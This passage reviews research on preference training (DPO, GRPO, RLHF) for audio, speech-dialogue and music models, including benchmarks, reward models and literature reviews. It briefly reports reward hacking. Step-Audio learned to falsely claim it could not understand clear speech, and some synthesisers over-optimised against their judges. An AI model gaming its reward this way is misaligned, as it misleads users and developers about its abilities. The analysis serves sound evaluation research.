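Supervised training produced most of the gain on all three benchmarks. DPO added 1.0 to 1.9 points, and GRPO raised scores on two benchmarks but lowered the score on the third. In the DPO stage, responses were preferred for reaching the right answer, so this stage also trained the model on correctness rather than on people's tastes.

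When Kim and colleagues removed the pairs that show a mistake being corrected and added more pairs of the other types, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on MMAR and 1.6 on MMSU, and barely changed on MMAU. Putting the corrected mistakes into supervised training instead lowered accuracy, probably because the model learned to imitate the mistakes as well as the corrections.

When the model stopped to check itself, the check corrected a wrong answer in 8.7% of those responses and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 4.9%. The net gain of 3.8 percentage points is statistically significant, but more than a third of the changes in correctness made the answer worse.

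### Whether the models listen better

The gains in these papers look very different, mostly because their starting points do. All three trained Qwen2.5-Omni and tested it on MMAU test-mini.

| Method | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-R1 | 73.4% | 77.2% | 3.8 points |
| Evolving rubrics | 65.2% | 78.0% | 12.8 points |
| Long Listening Thoughts, with GRPO | 71.5% | 78.7% | 7.2 points |

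The scores before training span 8.2 points for nominally the same model, presumably because prompts and scoring differed. The final scores are within 1.5 points of each other, a difference that could be due to chance on 1,000 questions. A low starting score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, which training can fix without improving the model's audio perception.

A higher score may also come from better guessing. Researchers can test this directly by asking the same questions with the audio removed, or replaced by another recording, before and after training. Suppose a model scores 60% with the audio and 40% without it, and training raises these scores to 66% and 46%. The audio adds 20 points both before and after training, so the six-point gain came from handling the text better. If the score without audio had stayed at 40%, the gain would have depended on the audio.

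In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Omni with GRPO on audio questions and tested it with and without the audio. They concluded that much of the improvement came from better reasoning about text. They also found that training on text questions alone improved the model's answers about audio. This is the strongest evidence against treating benchmark gains as proof of better audio perception. Better perception could still explain the rest of the improvement, and the result may not apply to training with self-made audio tasks or rubrics, which Omni-R1 did not use.

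The newer papers offer only indirect evidence on the question. In the rubric experiment, accuracy on MMSU rose from 42.5% to 52.8% for questions classed as perception and from 79.8% to 80.5% for those classed as reasoning. Better listening would produce this pattern, but the reasoning questions had less room for improvement, and perception questions can also be easier to guess after training. Audio-R1's largest gain on MMAU was 18 points on temporal reasoning, a category of only 56 questions. Speaker analysis on MMAR and recognition of sound events on MMAU did not improve, while questions about professional knowledge rose by 8 points.

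Kim and colleagues replaced the audio with written descriptions and gave them to a text model. Its accuracy rose as the descriptions included more about pitch, timbre and timing, so knowing how a clip sounds helps on these benchmarks. But the experiment did not test whether the trained audio model gets the same details from the recording.

Reasoning that mentions sounds is weak evidence as well. In one example from *Long Listening Thoughts*, the model reported water splashes and a boat engine and chose a log flume. It then wrote that it would listen more carefully, said there was no water or boat engine, described metallic clanking, and correctly chose a roller coaster. The two accounts were equally fluent, but at least one described sounds that were not in the clip.

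Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Listen, Pause, and Reason* that models often rely on the transcript when a sound is hard to describe. They try to prevent this by first training on questions with separate notes on the speakers and the background noise, then using GRPO to reward correct answers and consistent reasoning. A test that changed the sound but kept the words the same would show whether such training works. For example, a model could be asked the same question about a sentence spoken once calmly and once angrily, where the correct answer depends on the tone. A model that relied on the transcript would give the same answer both times.

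## Preference training for spoken conversation

A voice assistant's reply can go wrong in its content (what it says), its delivery (how it sounds) or its timing (when it starts and stops). Suppose someone says they have missed the last train home. One reply waits for them to finish and suggests a night bus, but in a cheerful voice. Another sounds sympathetic but interrupts them and offers no advice. If a listener prefers the first reply, their single label doesn't record whether the advice or the timing decided it. DPO then makes everything about the first reply more likely, including the cheerful voice.

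A turn-based system replies only after the user's turn has ended, so its preference pairs mostly concern content and delivery. A full-duplex system listens while it speaks, so it must also keep choosing whether to stay silent. Moshi, an open full-duplex model from the lab Kyutai, produces one text token and eight audio codes every 80 milliseconds, while taking in eight codes of the user's speech. The text token is either part of a word Moshi is saying or padding. Ten seconds of output therefore contain 125 text tokens, many of them padding, and 1,000 audio codes.

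A brief silence can mean that the user has finished or is only hesitating, so a system that replies quickly risks interrupting. *FLEXI* (2025), a benchmark for full-duplex systems, found that Moshi's short delays came largely from starting to reply too early.

### Scoring a transcript

In late 2024, the survey *WavChat* described preference training for spoken dialogue as "virtually absent" and named Align-SLM as the pioneer. *Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) trained TWIST, a model that continues a recording without producing text. TWIST doesn't hold conversations, but it has a related problem, since its continuations often ramble or repeat themselves.

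TWIST generated several continuations of a three-second audiobook excerpt. Whisper transcribed them, and Mistral 7B, a text model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely and meaningful each one was. Continuations that scored at least 3 could serve as the chosen output for DPO, and those that scored 1 could serve as the rejected output. Very repetitive continuations were always rejected.

The researchers also tried ranking by perplexity, which is low when a text model can predict the words well. This halved the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter TWIST's output, but the model's accuracy at telling a story's real ending from an unrelated one fell from 69.7% to 67.7%. Training on Mistral's ratings raised that accuracy to 74.2%, while further imitation on the same recordings raised it to only 70.7%.

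The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 75.4% to 86.8% with more data and a second round that used stricter thresholds. However, its ratings suggest some over-optimisation. After two rounds on the smaller dataset, Mistral rated the model's continuations above the real ones (3.22 against 2.89). GPT-4o, which was not used in training, rated them below the real ones (3.56 against 4.25), though above the untrained model's (2.70).

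Lin and colleagues also checked whether DPO had raised the scores from the recogniser and the text model while making the speech sound worse. Predicted audio quality stayed about the same for the smaller model and rose from 3.80 to 4.09 for the larger one after those two rounds. This is reassuring, but training TWIST could do little to make the sound worse, because its tokens mostly encode content and a separate network, which the researchers did not train, turns them into a voice.

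### Separate pairs for separate qualities

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes preference labels less ambiguous by building a separate set of pairs for each conversational quality. Its turn-based system writes a reply as text before speaking it. For content, the system writes ten replies to a turn from a real telephone conversation, and a text model scores them. The DPO loss for these pairs covers only the text.

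For the delivery pairs, the system speaks the same text ten times. The researchers rank the readings by predicted quality (UTMOS), by WER, or by how closely their emotion matches that of the human speaker's actual reply. Both clips in a pair are readings of the same text, so the label cannot reflect a better answer. The four sets contain 165,700 pairs in total.

The table's second row combines results from separate models, each trained on one kind of pair and tested on the matching measure. The emotion rank is a system's average position among five systems, so lower is better.

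| Pairs used for training | Content score (out of 10) | UTMOS | WER | Emotion rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| One kind at a time | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Content, quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| All four kinds | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Each kind of pair improved the quality it targeted. Training on all four kinds together kept most of the gains in content and sound, but made the emotional match worse than before training. Arora and colleagues suggest that the content judge favours safe, generic replies, which leave less room for expression. They found some such replies in the trained model's output.

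A full-duplex system raises another difficulty, because it must produce part of its reply before anyone can judge the whole. The researchers' duplex model works in short blocks, and they add up the log-probabilities:

log π(y | x) = sum over blocks b of log π(y_b | everything heard and said before block b)

One label for the complete reply then trains every block, so nobody has to score partial sentences. ROUGE-L, which measures word sequences shared with the human replies, rose from 19.8 to 23.1, but the content score barely changed, from 5.95 to 6.00. None of the pairs rewarded better timing, so this experiment shows how to apply DPO to a duplex model but not how to improve its turn-taking. All the main results come from automatic measures, and the content judge used for testing belongs to the same model family as the one used for training.

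### Limiting preference updates to the text

Many conversational models use the same parameters to generate text and speech. *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines why preference training can damage the voice of such a model. Suppose the model gives a right answer and a wrong answer in equally good voices. GRPO adjusts the probability of every token in both replies, including hundreds of speech tokens that didn't affect the reward. These changes are largely random with respect to voice quality, but they don't cancel exactly, so the rhythm and tone of the voice can drift over many updates.

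Measurements of the gradients support this account. The update from the text tokens was much stronger than the update from the speech tokens, and the two were nearly perpendicular on average, so improving the text did little to improve the speech.

The reward was also less reliable for delivery than for content. It came from Gemini-2.5-Pro, and the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ratings of multiple replies to the same prompt. For VITA-Audio, one of the two models they trained, the average rank correlation was 0.50 for content and 0.15 for delivery. Part of the gap may arise because the replies differed less in delivery, which would make them harder to rank.

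WavAlign therefore applies GRPO only to the text tokens, and uses imitation of good examples to keep the speech stable:

loss = (1 − λ) · imitation loss + λ · GRPO loss on text tokens

The weight λ changes during training. Before smoothing, it is

λ = 0.8 · σ(k · (best reward − 3)) · variance of rewards / 4

where k sets how sharply the weight rises once the best reply scores above 3 out of 5. If four replies score 2, 3, 4 and 5, the variance is 1.25 and λ is at most 0.25. If all four score 4, λ is zero and the model only imitates, because the scores contain no preference.

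The ablations on VITA-Audio vary which tokens GRPO affects and how λ is set. The reasoning score is an average over four benchmarks, and expressiveness is scored on a five-point scale.

| GRPO applied to | Weighting | Reasoning score | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 51.9 | 2.55 |
| All tokens | Fixed, half and half | 48.7 | 2.48 |
| Text tokens | Fixed, half and half | 52.6 | 2.60 |
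| All tokens | Adaptive | 48.8 | 2.50 |
| Text tokens | Adaptive, no smoothing | 53.2 | 2.53 |
| Text tokens | Adaptive, smoothed | 55.2 | 2.92 |

Applying GRPO to all tokens made the model worse than the original on both measures under every weighting tested. Applying it only to text tokens made the model better than the original on both, and smoothing the weight accounted for most of the remaining gain in expressiveness. But Gemini-2.5-Pro also graded expressiveness, so some of that gain may reflect biases in its grading.

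Pure GRPO on all tokens did, however, slightly raise the expressiveness of the second model, KimiAudio, from 2.56 to 2.65. DPO on all tokens was far more harmful, lowering expressiveness to 1.22 for VITA-Audio and 1.70 for KimiAudio. DPO on VITA-Audio's text tokens alone left its expressiveness at 2.56.

In a blind comparison on 80 prompts, people preferred the WavAlign version of VITA-Audio on 69% of prompts and the original on 18%. This is good evidence that the complete method helps. However, the comparison did not include a version trained on all tokens, so the evidence for limiting GRPO to text comes only from the automatic scores.

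### Judging a whole conversation

Better rewards for delivery would make it safer to train the speech tokens directly. *SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model for this purpose. The model takes several turns of conversation as input, unlike the single-clip judges discussed earlier, and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on two kinds of automatically built pairs.

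In the first kind of pair, the chosen version is a conversation recorded in a studio or taken from YouTube or a television sitcom, and the rejected version is a synthetic reading of the same words. In the second kind, a language model writes a formal dialogue and then rewrites it with fillers and sentence fragments. The same synthesiser speaks both versions, and the informal one is chosen. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs.

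| Judge | Recording against synthetic copy | Informal against formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, prompted | 51.9% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o Audio, prompted | 51.1% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 72.6% | 98.8% |
| SpeechJudge | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| SDiaReward, 7 billion parameters | 96.6% | 97.2% |

The two commercial models recognised conversational wording almost perfectly but did much worse when the words were identical. SDiaReward did well on both, though it had been trained on pairs built the same way.

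A model could reach 96.6% just by detecting synthetic speech. To check whether SDiaReward was doing this, Lu and colleagues tested it on three synthesisers absent from its training data. It scored the recording above the synthetic speech in 91% to 98% of pairs, while an existing deepfake detector reached only 39% on one of the three. Of the synthesisers, SDiaReward scored the one designed for dialogue highest. Lu and colleagues conclude that it measures how natural the conversation sounds, not just low-level traces of synthesis.

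The test does not establish this, because a better detector of synthetic speech would also pass. On 20 randomly chosen pairs, people agreed with the label only 77% of the time. SDiaReward's much higher accuracy suggests it relies partly on cues that don't affect people's preferences. A stronger test would use pairs of synthetic conversations with the same words, ranked by listeners. The researchers have not yet trained a dialogue model on SDiaReward's scores.

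In *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the dialogue model scores its own replies for emotion, prosody and naturalness, with a limit on WER. This avoids using an outside judge of delivery, but the model cannot correct a flat voice if it fails to detect it.

Models trained for conversation can also learn shortcuts that don't arise when reading a fixed text. *Step-Audio* (2025) presents a 130-billion-parameter speech model from StepFun that learned during RLHF to claim it couldn't understand clear speech. Such a reply is polite and contains no factual errors, so a reward model may score it above a flawed answer. Preference pairs can discourage this shortcut by making the claim the rejected response after clear speech and the chosen response after unintelligible speech. The pairs with unintelligible speech matter because a model that never admits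 to mishearing will guess what was said.

StepFun later found a different fault, that audio models trained mainly on questions with checkable answers gave mechanical, emotionally flat replies. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) attributes this to the training and adds RLHF with a reward model that scores the whole interaction.

### Learning from conversations with users

Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, built preference pairs for both content and timing. They let many people talk freely to Moshi, transcribed the conversations with word timings, and discarded the users' audio for privacy. They used Mistral Large 2 to look for bad replies in the transcripts and write better ones, then recreated the users' speech with a synthesiser, keeping the original timing.

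In an interruption pair, the rejected reply cuts the user off and the chosen one waits for the user to finish. In a silence pair, Moshi fails to answer in the rejected version and answers promptly in the chosen one. The text model could not always judge timing reliably from the transcripts, so a program also searched for these faults.

As in WavAlign, DPO worked best when the loss covered only the text tokens. Accuracy on spoken questions was 39.2%, compared with about 35% when the loss also covered audio. A text-only loss can still teach timing because Moshi produces a text token in every frame. For example, waiting another second means producing about 12 more padding tokens.

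The next table compares training on different kinds of pairs. Safety accuracy covers both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

| Pairs used | Number | Question accuracy | Safety accuracy | Reply length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.1% | 70.9% | 21 |
| Content only | 30,045 | 36.7% | 67.7% | 27 |
| Interruptions | 16,177 | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26 |
| Silences | 72,223 | 39.4% | 77.2% | 89 |
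| Final mixture | 93,490 | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51 |

Pairs that taught Moshi to speak up improved its answers more than pairs that corrected what it said. There were more than twice as many speak-up pairs, which may partly explain the difference. A model that answers more often and at greater length has more chances to say the right word, so the gain doesn't necessarily reflect better knowledge. The final mixture used fewer speak-up pairs to keep Moshi from talking too much.

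People then talked with the original and trained models, and annotators rated transcripts of 99 conversations with each. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained model was more coherent, engaging and relevant. In longer ones it remained more engaging, but the other results were mixed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that most pairs corrected only the first bad reply in a conversation. The annotators judged text, but readers and listeners can prefer different answers. The study also did not directly measure how often Moshi interrupted people.

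Later work rewards timing explicitly. *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to Moshi and the related model PersonaPlex. It uses separate rewards for handling pauses, taking turns, interruptions and backchannels (short responses such as "mm-hm"), and another for content. The timing rewards are hand-written rules, an approach that becomes harder to scale as developers add more aspects of conversation, according to the model card for Kyutai's *moshika-rl-seamless*.

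*HiPLEX* (2026) reports that, with its method, the same two models started talking during a user's pause or backchannel less often than with GRPO. Moshi also responded faster after an interruption. But PersonaPlex responded more slowly and was less likely to take its turn when the user had finished, so the trade-off between patience and promptness remained.

### Refusing harmful requests

The clearest results on harmful spoken requests come from the Moshi experiment, which used Mistral Large 2 to identify faults, including safety problems. After training, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.3% on ALERT, a collection of unsafe requests, and from 61.8% to 70.4% on XSTest, which also penalises refusals of harmless requests. In one example, the original model offered tips for a break-in, while the trained model declined. Training on the same preference pairs also improved a version of Moshi with a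 different voice, by an average of 11 points over the two tests.

Training on content pairs alone left the ALERT score unchanged and lowered XSTest accuracy to 55.4%, while silence pairs raised both. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from Moshi answering harmless requests it had previously ignored.

Preference training for goals other than safety can weaken refusals. In the WavAlign experiments, VITA-Audio scored 94.1 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before training. DPO lowered the score to 65.0 when applied to all tokens, and to 71.3 even when applied to text alone. GRPO instead raised it slightly, to 96.3, and the complete WavAlign method reached 97.1. The training set contained very few safety examples, and the DPO pairs came from general ratings of content and delivery.

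Kyutai likewise observed that the conversational style of the training data can change a model's safety behaviour, and proposed adding safety rewards or constraints to reinforcement learning. Existing tests would catch only some of the possible failures, because they check how a model responds to the words of a request. The same words can be spoken in a voice that conveys distress or suggests that the speaker is a child.

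## What literature reviews count and which areas have few studies

Literature reviews try to identify unstudied questions by collecting studies according to a rule and counting them. In 2025, Broukhim and colleagues published what they believe is the first systematic review of preference learning for audio. Their main finding is that only 30 of about 500 papers (6%) applied preference learning to audio.

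### How the search reached 30 studies

The researchers searched Google Scholar on 19 March 2025 for papers from 2020 onwards. The full text had to contain "audio", "music" or "acoustic", along with "preference learning", "RLHF", "DPO" or "KTO" (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which can learn from single outputs marked good or bad). They searched six leading venues for machine learning and audio research, and the preprint server arXiv. Preprints also had to be in the most-cited fifth for their year, meaning at least 90 citations for 2023 and 13 for 2024. The researchers then followed up 60 works that other papers cited.

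| Where the papers came from | Examined | Included |
|---|---|---|
| Six venues | 116 | 10 |
| Preprints | 345 | 7 |
| Cited works | 60 | 13 |
| Total | 521 | 30 |

Fifteen of the review's 30 studies concern emotion, nine generation, five speech and voice processing, and one retrieval. The review's detailed list instead puts eight studies under generation and six under speech. One person screened all the papers, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have decided differently.

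The 6% is a share of the papers examined, not of audio research. All the search results already contained a term for preference training, so the figure mostly measures how precise the search was. A looser search that found the same 30 studies among 5,000 papers would have given 0.6%. Within the review, the 30 studies also make up 16% of the 187 papers that applied preference learning to any subject and 33% of the 90 that dealt with audio. Measuring how much audio research uses preference learning would require sampling audio papers without regard to their methods.

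The search also missed relevant work. Broukhim and colleagues left out the terms "speech", "spoken" and "ASR" (automatic speech recognition) because they brought in too many irrelevant papers or added too little. This may have excluded few relevant papers, since most speech papers use the word "audio" somewhere in the text. The citation threshold probably excluded more, because it removed about 1,300 of roughly 1,600 preprints before anyone read them. At least five 2024 studies described earlier are missing from the review's 30: Tango 2, TangoFlux, Align-SLM, UNO, and the comparison of preference pairs by Tian and colleagues. The review includes only one study of text-to-audio generation, BATON, and adding Tango 2 and TangoFlux would have raised that count to three.

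Nine of the 30 studies appeared before 2020, all on emotion. The keyword search only covered papers from 2020 onward, so these nine must have come from citations. Papers on emotion tend to cite each other, so following their references would rarely lead to early ranking work on other subjects. The shift from emotion recognition to generation that the review describes is probably real, but its sample can't show how completely emotion dominated the early years.

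The review's findings also went out of date quickly. None of the eleven studies in its table of modern training methods used GRPO, which has since become common in speech synthesis and audio question answering. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites four studies of preference or reward training for speech synthesis that appeared within six months of the review's search: F5R-TTS in April 2025, CosyVoice 3 in May, the paper on the INTP dataset in July, and a study of GRPO for language-model synthesisers in September. The description "few studies" was fair in early 2025, at least for generation, but it is no longer accurate for speech synthesis.

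### The suggested threshold of 50,000 pairs

Broukhim and colleagues suggest that about 50,000 preference pairs is a critical threshold, beyond which better data helps more than additional data, and recommend that developers plan data collection accordingly. The number comes from one experiment, in which SpeechAlign gained no more from 250,000 pairs than from 50,000. That comparison doesn't show where the gains levelled off, which could have been well below 50,000.

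The experiment also used only one synthesiser and one kind of pair, which compared a recording with the model's own speech. The results of Tian and colleagues suggest that such pairs may have been too easy to teach the model more.

Other experiments suggest that the useful amount of preference data depends heavily on the task. In Yao and colleagues' speech experiments, ordinary DPO improved greatly between 1,000 and 5,000 training utterances. Zhou, Liu and Cao got more than half of their gain in captioning scores from the first 100 human choices. A general rule would require learning curves for several tasks and several kinds of pair, ideally with listeners judging the results. Until those curves exist, 50,000 is not a minimum or a point at which a developer should stop collecting.

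### What the three reviews agree on

Herremans and Roy wrote their 2025 review of music generation to argue for preference training. They don't describe a literature search or count papers. They mostly discuss the systems MusicRL, DiffRhythm+ and their own Text2midi-InferAlign. The 2024 survey by Winata and colleagues is much broader, covering text, images and speech. It sorts training methods by features such as how they collect samples and whether the reward applies to whole outputs or single tokens.

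All three reviews call for work on more languages or cultures and warn against relying on automatic scores. They also recommend shared benchmarks, though for different purposes. Winata and colleagues want to compare training methods, because new methods often beat poorly tuned baselines. Herremans and Roy want tests of long pieces and diverse musical traditions. Broukhim and colleagues want a common set of metrics and listening-test formats.

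This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because both audio reviews rely on MusicRL for their claims that automatic metrics capture musical preference poorly. Winata and colleagues base their warnings about automatic judges mainly on text models.

Reviewers may call an area underexplored when it has no studies, or when it has a few whose results nobody has replicated or tested with listeners. An area with no studies needs a first experiment, while an area with one promising result needs a listening test or replication by a second team. Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved several of the gaps named in the reviews into the second group.

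### Languages, accents and cultures

Broukhim and colleagues found that most studies used English or Mandarin. Several experiments described earlier have since used Korean or Japanese, and Cai and colleagues report results for 22 languages.

*Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward that works for English may need changes for other languages. Many Japanese characters have several readings. The character for "person", for example, is read *hito* on its own but *jin* in the word for a Japanese person. If a synthesiser picks the wrong reading, a speech recogniser may still write the correct character, so the transcript does not show the error. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a recogniser that writes kana, the Japanese phonetic script, and compared its output with the correct reading.

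They trained the same model with GRPO on each type of transcript. The table gives error rates on the characters whose reading they tested.

| Training | Kana recogniser used as reward | Separate recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 16.7% |
| Supervised, on sentences written for specific readings | 7.6% | 13.8% |
| GRPO, ordinary transcripts | 9.7% | 14.8% |
| GRPO, kana transcripts | 7.2% | 11.5% |

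The kana reward did better even when measured with a recogniser not used in training. It also reached its best result after 4,000 steps, compared with 18,000 for the ordinary reward. Supervised training came close to the kana reward on the first recogniser, but used about twice as much data. Without a KL penalty, the kana reward made the speech more than twice as long within a few thousand steps.

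Zhu and colleagues ran no listening test. The reward also can't detect pitch accent errors, because kana don't mark pitch accent, which distinguishes *hashi* meaning "chopsticks" from *hashi* meaning "bridge" in standard Japanese. Since the correct reading is known in advance, the method trains on correct answers rather than preferences. It improves pronunciation in a language outside the usual two, but doesn't show what Japanese listeners prefer.

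As of early 2025, Broukhim and colleagues had found few studies of how accent or culture affects results. Preference training can reduce the variety of accents a model produces. If 60% of a panel prefer the accent they hear every day, a reward model will score that accent higher, and reinforcement learning can then make it more common in all the output. A panel drawn from one region would not notice that other accents had become rarer. To check for this, developers could have speakers of each accent rate the model before and after training.

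Herremans and Roy point out that current music evaluations mostly reflect recent Western music, such as rock, pop and electronic. They cite a large cross-country study from 2018 that linked musical preferences to culture. Reward models such as TuneJury pool the choices of all their listeners, so they learn an average of preferences that may differ between cultures.

### Older listeners and individual taste

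Older people may need slower or clearer speech, but long preference tests tire them quickly. Han and colleagues therefore had healthcare professionals from a Hong Kong hospital record 125 texts in Cantonese twice, once as if speaking to an older adult and once in the style of a news broadcast. They trained a reward model to score the first style above neutral speech, then used it with a pronunciation score in GRPO. The preference pairs are built automatically, using a rule that marks the speech meant for older adults as better.

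With this reward model, the synthesiser exaggerated the slow style and filled its speech with pauses. In one example, the reward model gave two generated versions scores of 3.50 and 3.67, higher than the human recording's 2.67. Han and colleagues responded by repeatedly adding the synthesiser's own output to the reward model's training data, ranked below the professionals' recordings. Eight people aged 66 to 83 then rated ten clips from each system.

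| Speech | Pauses per clip | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' recordings | 5.4 s | 3.45 |
| Starting model | 3.4 s | 2.53 |
| Imitation of the recordings | 5.4 s | 3.55 |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | 11.5 s | 2.70 |
| GRPO, updated reward model | 5.4 s | 3.78 |

The intended listeners judged the result, which is valuable and rare in this literature. However, imitation alone produced most of the improvement, and the further gain of 0.23 is uncertain because only eight people listened. The panel also rated the professionals' recordings below the best synthetic speech, so the professionals' style may not be quite what older people want. Han and colleagues plan to include younger adults in later tests, which would show whether the two age groups differ. A comprehension test would also be useful, since the original aim was better understanding and the panel rated only how much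 they liked each clip.

Herremans and Roy describe personalisation as largely unexplored. Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026), in *MusicTwins*, address one part of it by training an audio-language model to predict what a particular person would write about a piece of music. They collected posts by 85 Reddit users, matched the works mentioned to recordings, mostly of classical music, and turned the posts into 1,276 question-answer pairs. The model receives a summary of the person's background, personality and musical habits, and can look up relevant posts. They first used supervised training, then a form of GRPO in which a language model judged how closely each answer matched what the person had written.

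The average score for musical responses rose from 45.5 to 56.7 out of 100 on 600 questions about ten people who were not in the training data. The questions closest to predicting taste, such as which of several performances a person prefers, have no direct precedent in that person's posts. On these, similarity to the real answer rose from about 2.3 to 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the model's answers still often differed from what the person thought.

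A language model also did the scoring in this test, and the ten people took no part. Their posts are only a sample of their views, and tastes change. MusicTwins doesn't generate music either. A direct test of personalisation would adapt one generator to a listener's choices and another to someone else's, then ask the listener to compare their music blind.

### Speech translation

The translation experiment by Zhou, Liu and Cao produced text. In *NaturalFlow*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to a system that translates spoken French into spoken English while the speaker is still talking. Such systems often pause mid-sentence to wait for more input. Slightly longer phrasing can fill these pauses, so the researchers built preference pairs that favour translations with fewer pauses.

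For each French clip, the system generated 32 translations. The researchers measured each translation's silence as a share of the time between its first and last sound, and its accuracy by the BLEU score of its transcript. They divided the translations into five equal groups by silence. The chosen translation came from the group with the second-least silence, and rejected translations could come from any other group, including the one with the least. The chosen translation also had to have a clearly higher BLEU score than the rejected one.

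This unusual rule for selecting the chosen translations keeps the model's speech intelligible. When the chosen translations instead came from the group with the least silence, the model learned to speak without pauses, too fast to be intelligible, and BLEU fell to about 1.5. The table gives results for the full method.

| Test set | Average clip | Silence | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS-C | 5.6 s | 8% to 8% | 30.3 to 25.3 |
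| VoxPopuli | 11.4 s | 12% to 10% | 19.2 to 17.4 |
| mTEDx | 35.8 s | 26% to 21% | 32.9 to 33.3 |
| Audio-NTREX | 42.1 s | 17% to 13% | 24.1 to 24.0 |

The system paused less on long clips with almost no change in accuracy, but on short clips accuracy fell and there was little silence to remove. Lee and colleagues ran their listening test on CVSS-C, the set with the largest loss of accuracy, using clips from the quarter where the original system paused most. Thirty people made about 150 judgments of naturalness and fluency, preferring the new version in 55% of cases and the original in 34%.

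The raters did not assess whether the translations were correct. Lee and colleagues report that, in studies of human interpreters, listeners took hesitant delivery as a sign of inaccuracy even when the content was the same, so smooth delivery could hide errors. The preference for fewer pauses is believable, but a test with bilingual listeners, or with questions about what the speaker said, would show whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The experiment also covers only one language pair in one direction.

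### Separation and restoration of sound

Broukhim and colleagues suggest noise cancelling, restoration and source separation as new uses for preference learning. However, one of the 30 studies they reviewed had already used PPO with predicted quality ratings to remove noise from speech.

*Breaking the Quality-Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is about isolating one person's voice from a recording of two people talking at once. The model receives a sample of the target voice and processes the mixture in 560-millisecond chunks. It generated 16 outputs for each mixture, and the researchers ranked them in three ways to build three sets of DPO pairs.

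Ranking by DNSMOS, a predicted quality score, raised that score but increased the word error rate (WER) from 12.9% to at least 16%. With a weaker penalty and longer training, WER reached 81%. The model had learned to smooth away the short bursts of noise that make up many consonants, because DNSMOS treats them as distortion. Ranking by WER did not improve WER. Ranking by similarity to a clean recording, measured with the pretrained speech network WavLM, lowered WER to 12.3%.

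The damage from DNSMOS is large and consistent enough to take seriously, but the improvement from WavLM is much less certain. Peng and colleagues report a 10.9% relative reduction in WER, but more than half of it came from a change to the network before preference training began. They tried 15 combinations of β and training length with the WavLM pairs, and only one beat the 12.9% starting point, so the result may be due to chance. This area needs a repeat of the experiment and, because no listeners compared the outputs, a listening test.

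### Full songs and public data

Herremans and Roy call long compositions a major challenge. Besides DiffRhythm+, they mention JAM, another song generator trained with DPO, and NotaGen, which uses a form of DPO for classical sheet music. They say DiffRhythm+ is especially coherent over long pieces. Studies have therefore applied preference training to full songs, but as noted earlier, the DiffRhythm+ listening test can't isolate the effect of DPO.

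Listening time is an obvious obstacle to better tests. A pair of three-minute songs takes six minutes to hear, compared with 40 seconds for a pair of the clips that MusicRL's users judged, so the same listening time yields one-ninth as many comparisons. Listeners may also remember little of the first song by the end of the second. Researchers could have them compare matching sections, such as two choruses, but this would not test whether the whole song is coherent.

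Public data was scarce when Broukhim and colleagues did their survey. They found six datasets in which people had directly compared audio clips, and four were public. The public datasets contain pop songs, music from different regions, acted speech and horror-game sounds, and none was designed for training a modern generator. The largest collection, MusicRL's, was private, as were all four datasets of automatically built pairs.

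Music now has more public data, including the roughly 22,000 pairs used for one version of TuneJury. Many of these pairs come from one collection, AIME, so reward models trained on them may share its biases. Herremans and Roy want larger open datasets that span cultures and record individual preferences. Such datasets would be most useful if they included each listener's choices as well as the majority label, the listener's language, and a few repeated pairs. These details would help researchers separate noise from taste.
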